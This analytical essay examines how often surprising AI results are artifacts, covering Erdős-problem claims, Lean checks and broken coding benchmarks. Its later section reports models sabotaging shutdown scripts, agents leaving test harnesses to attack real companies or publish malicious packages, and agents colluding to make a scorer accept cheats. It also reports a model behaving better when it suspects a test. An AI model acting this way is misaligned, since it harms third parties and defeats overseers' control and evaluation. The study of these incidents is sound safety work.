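An auditor can sample published papers from the field behind the invented speech study, but a frontier model's surprising results often arrive one at a time in company announcements. Sometimes the model's output is correct and only the announcement is wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that the company's GPT-5 model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, which the site listed as open only because Bloom didn't know of a solution.

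Weil deleted the post. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* criticises the phrase "found solutions", which could describe either a literature search or a proof. Exposing the mistake required knowing how the problems got their label, because the mathematics was correct and checking it would not have revealed the error.

### A study that counted its failures

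Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported everything they tried in their Erdős study, which shows how common such mistakes are. Their agent tried the 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open, and a built-in verifier passed 212 of its answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians found 12 of those too ambiguous to mark and rejected 137 of the other 200 as fundamentally flawed. The remaining 63 were technically correct, and five seemed to be new solutions.

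| Answers | Number | Share that seemed to be new solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Graded right or wrong | 200 | 2.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 8% |
| Correct and on the intended question | 13 | 38% |

Of the 63 correct answers, 58 (92%) were not new. Fifty of these solved misread or misstated problems, and eight matched known results. Among all 200 graded answers, 195 (97.5%) were not new solutions, mostly because they were wrong. The verifier was a weak filter, since fewer than a third of the answers it passed were correct. Its sensitivity is unknown because nobody graded the 488 answers it rejected.

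Many of the 50 misreadings arose because Feng and colleagues had not given the agent the definitions that Bloom's site uses, so it often chose a different but legitimate meaning of a technical term. A fuller prompt would probably have prevented many of these. In other cases, the website's version of a problem contained a copying error, or Erdős himself had written the problem down wrongly. The agent's solution to problem 75 was correct and nontrivial, but outside experts pointed out that the wording, copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, could not have been what he intended.

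For five of the eight known results, the agent itself identified the published solution, so they would become artifacts only if somebody announced them as new, as Weil did with GPT-5's. For the other three, the agent worked out an answer that people later found elsewhere. One had appeared as an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had answered Erdős's question. Another was a variant of a question from a 2012 test for selecting China's Mathematical Olympiad team. Feng and colleagues found no sign in the agent's reasoning that it had copied these solutions, but they warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without identifying the source.

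Searching the literature took longer than checking the proofs. The search helped cut the number of apparently new solutions from nine to five, which Feng and colleagues regard as an upper limit.

The 92% is weak evidence about AI mathematics in general for three reasons, one of which is the choice of problems. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports the mathematician's warning that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and that nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones. Somebody may have solved one of these obscure problems in passing without anyone noticing. DeepMind judged that none of the five new solutions deserved a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students.

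The study also describes the unscreened answers of a late-2025 model that later systems have far surpassed. DeepMind never announced the 50 misreadings as solutions, and the artifact rate must be far below 92% among results that a careful team has already tried to refute.

Some announcements had less screening. Feng and colleagues mention three other AI solutions, to problems 281, 333 and 1026, that people announced as new before learning that the literature had made them redundant. Tao called the solution to problem 281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026). He also described the AI's proof as rather different from earlier ones. The same article mentions a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, in which one or two in a hundred succeeded.

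### Tao's criticisms and a controlled test

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao said that most evidence of AI's mathematical ability had not come from controlled conditions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists his four criticisms and adds a fifth.

Tao's first criticism is reporting bias, since companies announce successes and not failures. When OpenAI published solutions to ten major problems in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*), but he did not say how many. Tao's second criticism is that companies often leave out the cost. OpenAI did give a figure for the ten, about $2,000 of computing at its public prices, but that covers only finding the solutions that worked.

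Tao's third concern is human guidance. Mathematically skilled users may have steered a model towards an answer, and readers can't tell without seeing the prompts. People also help when they choose among a model's answers. A project called First Proof tests AI on problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, and OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that people picked some of its entries as the best of a few attempts. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and a person can recognise the right answer, three independent attempts raise the success rate to 66%.

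The fourth is contamination from earlier literature, which ranges from reproducing a known proof to recombining known techniques in a way that would count as research if a person did it. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting of OpenAI's ten results used other mathematicians' recent ideas without proper citation, although OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Adamczewski and Bloom add that companies seldom run different models on the same problems, so it is unclear when AI first became able to prove these results.

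Their benchmark addresses most of these complaints. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, looking for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and without internet access or human help. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

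A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable resolved none. Repeat attempts make it unlikely that this gap was luck, which the totals alone could not rule out. GPT-6 Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and the other in all four, using three distinct arguments for each, while every other model failed on both.

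The test also had a small fault in its harness. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the software calculated its costs at an older model's rates, which were about half as high. As a result, the model's runs could cost nearly twice the intended budget. It disproved a third conjecture at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded this result, but if they had missed the mistake, the score would have been 4%.

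The 3% is a success rate, so it doesn't directly measure how often results are artifacts. GPT-6 Astra's other 66 attempts produced no accepted proof, so no one could have mistaken them for successes. In DeepMind's study, by contrast, 137 failures looked enough like solutions to pass the verifier.

The figure also reflects a small budget. With more money and more attempts, GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the 68 problems, at a total cost of over $220,000. It resolved none of 56 others in 172 completed attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, counted 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, with or without AI. OpenAI released proofs for many of these at once. A quarter of the problems, which Bloom had chosen for their difficulty, were solved within about two months.

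### The theorems of 2026

The explanations that accounted for 92% of DeepMind's correct answers are much less likely to apply to famous problems. If hundreds of specialists have worked on a question for decades, one of them very probably knows of any published solution, and they will have noticed if the standard wording makes the question trivial. Bloom, who had objected to using Erdős problems to measure AI progress, makes an exception for three famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture.

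OpenAI had also changed how it announced results. When its model disproved that conjecture in May 2026, the company published outside mathematicians' remarks alongside the proof. One of those mathematicians was Bloom, who had rebuked Weil seven months before, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that human researchers adapted the technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture, which indicates that the original proof had mathematical substance.

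Larger results followed. In September OpenAI's model proved that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, which settled one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991 and which limits how long waves can stay sharply focused. RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) reports that they found the proof on 18 October and formalized it in Lean the next day. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room one needs to turn a needle. Mathematicians had previously proved it only up to three dimensions.

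The same release included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that certain problems are too hard for any computer to solve quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes the hypothesis as widely believed and the basis of hundreds of papers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

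These theorems show that some of the most surprising results credited to AI are genuine. They can't show how often such results are genuine, because they are all successes. The closest available figure comes from the mass release of 6 October, in which OpenAI published results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had posed to its agents, or about 9%. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that the company released no data on which problems the agents failed to solve. The 9% figure also doesn't show how many wrong proofs the agents wrote, which is the number someone would most need to judge an unchecked proof from the same model.

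OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day because of a sign error in a proof, and it revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The 0.4% withdrawn is a minimum, because many of the papers run to more than 100 pages and specialists had barely begun to read them. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) notes that all three came from the part of the release without Lean proofs. Most of the release lacked them. Hindustan Times counted Lean code for 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%, while Techno-Science put the share of main results with a Lean version at about 42%.

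OpenAI has not released any of its model's 1,147-page proof that Yang-Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a committee of five physicists will keep the proof private until they are convinced that it is correct. Until then, outsiders can judge the proof only by the company's track record.

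### What a machine-checked proof rules out

A Lean proof can be invalid because its writer left a gap marked with a placeholder, added the conclusion as an assumption, redefined a term to make the statement trivial, or tampered with the checking software. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against all of these. They ran each model in a sealed container and took out only its proof file. A separate program then compiled the file, confirmed that it proved exactly the stored statement with the stored definitions, allowed only Lean's three standard axioms, and replayed every step through Lean's core. Because this program ran outside the container, a model could not have dodged it the way Sakana AI's system dodged its correctness check.

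| Possible artifact | Does the check exclude it? |
|---|---|
| A false step in the proof | Yes |
| A hidden assumption or altered definition | Yes, if the checker looks for them |
| A formal statement that differs from the question people meant | No |
| A written paper that differs from the checked proof | No |
| A solution that already existed | No |
| Unreported human help | No |
| Unreported failures | No |

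The formal statement is the weak point, because somebody has to translate each conjecture into Lean and the computer cannot check whether the translation is faithful. An earlier agent, whose results Adamczewski and Bloom summarise, attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, all with proofs that passed the check. The nine statements came from seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously solved. One depended on which meaning of "density" a reader prefers, and two remain open because the agent had settled only some parts of the problem or a variant of it. Under the earlier verdicts, these three results meant something narrower than "problem solved". For the newer benchmark, Bloom reviewed the 18 automatically translated statements, and the other 50 came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains.

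A correct Lean proof also doesn't show that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, because it equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, and asked it to translate that argument into Lean. The two expressions differ at *x* = 0, where the polynomial is 1 and the faulty version is −1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, so the theorem was verified even though the argument it was given was wrong.

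Bastounis and colleagues found subtler mismatches in the Navier-Stokes work. One lemma in OpenAI's written paper bounds a function and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker, and it reaches the bound by a different sum. For another estimate, the paper and the Lean code differ in both the bound and the argument. The researchers accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they conclude that the paper needs the same review as any other.

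How much this matters depends on the claim. The claim that solutions can blow up is safe, but referees have not yet assessed the claim to give a readable explanation of why they do. OpenAI told Hindustan Times that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

The check also doesn't establish who found a result first or who produced it. After the Navier-Stokes announcement, an academic who had been working with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI denies it. The company also says that nearly every paper in its October release came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating such claims as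 unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. His doubt is about who did the work, which doesn't affect whether the theorems are true but does matter for judging what a model can do unaided.

First Proof comes closest to testing that claim directly. In its second round, the organisers themselves ran four AI systems on ten problems whose solutions had never appeared in print or online. Thirty expert referees graded the answers without knowing who had written them, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Scientific American reports that in a looser pilot round in February, companies' internal efforts had far outperformed their public models. Either better models or more human help could explain that gap.

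### A disputed discovery in biology

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, and a recent dispute there is also about whether an AI's result was new and whether the AI had help. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN (2026) reported his objection in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

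Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

For now, this case should be classed as disputed. If Anthropic is right, two groups made the same discovery independently, and the agents deserve credit for finding something that had not been published. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the enzyme system is still real, but Claude did less by itself than claimed. A literature search could not have revealed the overlap, because the Copenhagen work was unpublished. The enzymes' function was still unknown in early October, so their importance is also unsettled.

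### Coding benchmarks

Benchmark scores pose a different problem because an artifact can raise or lower them. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, consists of 500 tasks drawn from real repairs to open-source software. The model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix without seeing the tests used to grade the fix. Three engineers reviewed each candidate task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

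OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the benchmark's tasks, which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. For example, one task required a function with a particular name, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features that nobody had asked for, and the remaining seven had various other problems.

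All these faults make a model look worse than it is. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks based on model failures, and unfair tests make failure more likely. If none of the other 362 tasks had such a fault, the rate would be 82 in 500, or 16%. A model with perfect skill and no inside knowledge could then score little more than 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

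The second problem raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. It may have solved them from memory. The tests for one task required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task in some cases. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of one fix when given little more than the task's identification number. This is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't measure the effect on scores, because OpenAI doesn't report what share of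 the tasks each model had memorized or how it scored on the rest.

When a benchmark has both faults, contamination can invalidate a comparison between models without making either look better than it is. Suppose that 20 of 100 tasks have unfair tests, and that two equally able models each solve 75% of the fair tasks. The first model fails all the unfair tests and scores 60%. The second saw the benchmark in training, passes ten of the unfair tests because it memorized what they require, and scores 70%. Its ten-point lead is an artifact, but its score is still below the 75% that both models achieve on fair tasks.

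OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as doubtful. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and teams of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

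Those figures are hard to reconcile with the top score unless models can still pass some broken tasks. The agents' review classed about 30 of its 200 broken tasks as mainly too lenient, which leaves 170 that were too strict, too vague or misleading. A model that failed all 170 but passed every other task would have 561 passes. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so at least 26 came from tasks on which a correct solution might well have failed. The engineers' count implies about 36 such passes. Good guesses and memory may each explain some of them.

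Lenient tests are the fault most likely to create a false surprise, because they let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI's reviewers found them to be the main problem in 4% to 9% of tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which appeared the day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark, reports that leniency was the most common fault in an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. Another task's tests rejected correct work because they expected "3 is not in this list" to be false for a list that didn't contain 3.

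The two audits probably differ partly because of how they found their cases. OpenAI filtered for cases partly by examining failed attempts, which helps to expose overly strict tests. Overly lenient tests produce no failures to investigate, so a random sample is a better way to find them. A commenter who says they audited the full benchmark put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%, close to OpenAI's figures when tasks with lenient tests are excluded.

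The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings. The company had discovered that some models didn't need to remember solutions because they were copying them from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past changes to the code.

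## Surprising behaviour of frontier models: shutdown resistance, break-ins and misalignment

Unlike a benchmark result, a report of bad behaviour usually includes a claim about the model's motive. For example, "The model disabled its shutdown script because it wanted to survive" contains three claims: that the model disabled the script, that it tends to do so, and that it did so in order to survive. A log can settle the first claim, and repeated runs can settle the second. The third requires an experiment whose result would be different if the model had another reason.

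Suppose newspapers report 100 cases of models defying their operators. The model did what the report describes in 95 of them, researchers can reproduce the behaviour by recreating the conditions in 70, and further tests support the reported motive in 20. Then 5% of the reports are wrong about the event, 30% describe behaviour that researchers can't reproduce, and 80% attribute a motive without good evidence. A single artifact rate for "AI misbehaviour" would hide these differences. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, also wants investigators to treat the questions separately. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it proposes that they establish what an agent did and under what conditions, and trace the cause to the model's training or deployment.

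### Shutdown resistance

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly told not to, so the behaviour recurs reliably in some models.

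Shutdown resistance also depended on the wording and position of the instructions. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it came in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it came in the user's message.

A team at Google DeepMind built a similar environment to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown. They read the model's written reasoning, which kept returning to the unfinished maths problems. The model had instructions to solve the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop it from solving them, with no indication of which took priority. The team then varied the instructions and ran 1,000 episodes of each version.

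| What the model was to do | Episodes in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance word of a shutdown | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Put allowing the shutdown above all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, knowing that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down only after handing in its answers | 100% |

DeepMind's team counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including attempts to save the answers or look at a file. The 7% compliance rate therefore does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of episodes. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two groups' percentages can't be compared.

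The wording that brought compliance to 100% both gave the shutdown priority and told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because Gemini had sometimes stopped responding, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the 16% non-compliance that remained before this change was therefore probably a misunderstanding about procedure.

A strong drive to survive should have been clearest when the model faced deletion. If such a drive caused resistance in even 1% of episodes, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 would be less than 1 in 20,000. The same instructions also eliminated resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini over 500 episodes. But a weak preference for survival that always gives way to clear instructions would have produced the same results, and DeepMind's team accepts that one could exist. Gemini also may not have believed the threat. In the version with the 84% compliance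 rate, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 89% of the non-compliant episodes.

Palisade replied that it had never attributed the behaviour to a general will to survive. It agrees that the behaviour comes largely from something like a drive to finish the task. DeepMind's team accepts that the original observation was real and raises a legitimate concern, since users can't foresee every conflict between their instructions. The team thinks such conflicts could cause accidents, but it sees little evidence that models pursue goals of their own.

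Palisade and DeepMind's team still differ on how far clear instructions solve the problem. Palisade says that telling models to put shutdown above everything else did not eliminate resistance in all the models it tested. DeepMind's team found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well in DeepMind's environment than the team's own prompts did. Both results can be right, because the models and prompts differed. But ambiguity is a weaker explanation for the models that interfered in up to 97% of trials despite an order not to, because that order leaves little doubt about what the operator wants.

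People also disagree about whether the motive matters. Some critics of DeepMind's reading say they worry about exactly this drive to finish tasks, because a model can pursue almost any goal better if nobody turns it off, so it doesn't need a survival instinct to resist. Neel Nanda of DeepMind answers that this is much less dangerous if the goal comes from the prompt, because a user can then override it with another sentence. The two sides disagree more about future models than about the experiment.

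Palisade's researchers also point out that readers of any such demonstration need to know how many scenarios the experimenters tried before they found the behaviour. A long search can turn up something alarming by chance, just as picking the best of many random seeds inflates a score. Palisade says it found shutdown resistance on roughly its second attempt, which makes a long search an unlikely explanation, but few published demonstrations include this number.

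In a tally of artifacts, the finding that some models sabotage a shutdown to finish a task should count as a result that held up. These experiments don't support the separate claim that models resist shutdown because they want to live.

### Anthropic's first diagnosis

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company found six runs in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

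In each test, a model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's computers. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model lost contact with its target and broke into unrelated systems nearby.

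Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had treated the description of the simulation in their instructions as true, which was arguably reasonable. The most recent of the three models also stopped once it identified its target as real, which gave the company some hope that newer models behave better.

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning in the models, which means reading the evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep going even when this could cause harm. The company also said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

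### How the second diagnosis differs

Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could have told that the system was real. It showed each output the model had received during the incident, without the surrounding context, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in only 1% of its actions.

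Anthropic then used resampling, which means returning to a chosen point in the record, changing something, and letting the model continue from there many times. Just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays with or without the evidence. If a sincere belief in the simulation had caused the behaviour, weakening that belief should have changed that rate.

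Mythos 5 did respond to the facts, but only when they were unmistakable. Telling it outright that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Reminding it which systems the task covered stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

The case that had reassured Anthropic in July turned out to be the luckiest. The company had seen the internal model stop once after recognising a real company, and couldn't tell from that whether it usually would. When researchers replayed the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If each block of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. But if whatever kept it going in one block also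 kept it going in the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the company as real but acted as if it had permission. Adding more evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it, from 69% of unedited replays to 67% of replays with the extra evidence. A notice that outsiders had no permission cut the rate to 23%, and the remaining cases were mostly harmless page reads. A direct prohibition cut it to zero. The three break-ins happened in the same kind of faulty test but had at least two different causes within the models.

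These tests are limited because other language models graded most of the answers, and an edited record never quite matches the situation the original model faced. Tools for reading the models' internal activity gave some hints that Mythos 5 doubted its own statements, but Anthropic calls this evidence weak. The company found no sign that the models had a goal beyond the assigned task, coordinated with each other, or tried to hide what they had done. It would therefore be wrong to say that "Claude tried to escape", even under the harsher diagnosis.

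### Two causes at once

The July and September statements are compatible, since the test and the model can both be at fault. Anthropic still believes that the break-ins would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. It also built a simulated version of the faulty test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The table also shows what would happen on a closed network, where the model cannot reach outsiders.

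| | Network closed | Network open by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 0% | about 80% |
| Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 | 0% | about 30% |

Closing the network would remove all of the harm. Replacing Mythos 5 with a newer model would remove 50 of the 80 percentage points, or about 63%. The two shares add up to more than 100% because the harm needs both an open network and a model that goes through with the attack. Asking what percentage of a break-in was "really" a harness fault therefore has no sensible answer. (The simulated rates are also uncertain, since the models acted only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right.)

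A base rate of artifacts shouldn't include every case with a harness fault. The open network undermines the claim that the models deliberately broke out, because they had no barrier to break, but not the claim that they attacked real companies despite good evidence that the companies were real.

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) helps separate the two causes because the internet access there was intentional. In July 2026, during one of the institute's tests, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of the runs (8%). Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, so the average is a poor guide to any one model.

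Kumari describes the follow-up in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Mythos 5 often continued even after the institute told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. In Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, it began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Since all four models faced the same situation, the difference must come from the models. The replays probably exaggerate the difference somewhat, because they start from a path that Mythos 5 itself had taken.

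### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth break-in, because the AI agent it used to find runs in which Claude might have reached the internet overlooked a set of them. Staff found these runs in August while gathering records for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out the break-in in January. It had accidentally damaged its own test target and tried to abandon the task, but another fault in the harness prevented it from quitting.

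The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. It first flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Neither total is a useful denominator for estimating how often the models behave this way. Seven runs out of 481 million is about one in 69 million, but in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to break into anything. That estimate requires the number of runs in which Claude had an open network, a task to attack something and no legitimate way to succeed. In Anthropic's simulation of such conditions, the rate for Mythos 5 was 80%.

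The second search found all four known incidents, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could still be as low as 40%. Its result also depends on the severity threshold Anthropic chose. The company later disclosed more incidents that it considers less serious. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that one Claude model sent the police a false tip about a murder, and that others submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

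An outside investigation by METR could test Anthropic's second diagnosis, which is still the company's assessment of its own product. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says that METR has broad access to transcripts and staff under an initial eight-week agreement that the two sides can extend. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says it concerns the pace of the company's research and is separate from the inquiry into the break-ins.

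METR (2026) has already reported on the OpenAI case, and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026), whose organisation, Redwood Research, took part in the investigation, explains that the agents were mainly trying to make the test's scoring program accept cheats. That effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, which 700 agents joined. Here too, the outside investigators found that the agents' motive was tied to the assigned task and that the harness had failed to contain them.

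Later models behave differently in such tests, so the rates go out of date quickly. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives results for more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by going outside a deliberately weakened test environment. Mythos 5 went outside it in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was in a test. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test, and Anthropic says that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

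### Rebuilding reported incidents

Companies can replay their own transcripts, but outsiders usually have only a news story or a blog post. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a system for testing such reports. The system collects public accounts of AI agents causing harm, rebuilds the situations offline with invented data, and runs current models in them.

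Checking 253 incident records against the most detailed source available gave some idea of how often the first claim, that the event happened, is wrong. Of these, 168 matched the source, 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name, seven remained unconfirmed, and two contradicted the source. In one of those two, a headline had blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. So at most nine records (4%) failed this check, though the most detailed source was often the company or victim involved, and could also be wrong.

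Each replication comes with a matched control, which is the same situation without the feature blamed in the incident report. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had ordered a freeze on changes. The report attributes the deletion to a database that development work shared with the live site. Wang and colleagues built a project in which running the routine software tests erases live records, and a control in which the same tests use a temporary database. The models erased the records in about half of the sessions that replicated the incident and in none of the 15 control sessions. Without the control, nobody could tell whether the models would have deleted something even without the shared database.

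Other safeguards keep the experimenters from building the result into the test. A program checks the files and records for harm, without relying on the agent's account. A model from a different company reviews each replication. The builders may not add any pressure, prohibition or hint that isn't in the report.

Five models from four companies were tested on 108 replications of 96 incidents, with three runs per model in each condition. They caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control sessions.

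| Outcome across the five models | Replications |
|---|---|
| Supported: significantly more harm than in the control | 32 |
| Suggestive: some harm, but too little to be significant | 23 |
| Not reproduced: no harm in any incident session | 51 |
| Harm, but no control to compare with | 2 |

If a replication produced harm in two of 15 incident sessions and none of 15 control sessions, the result would count as suggestive, because chance alone would produce a gap that large 24% of the time. If it produced harm in six of 15 incident sessions and no control sessions, that probability would be below 1%. Wang and colleagues also corrected for running many comparisons.

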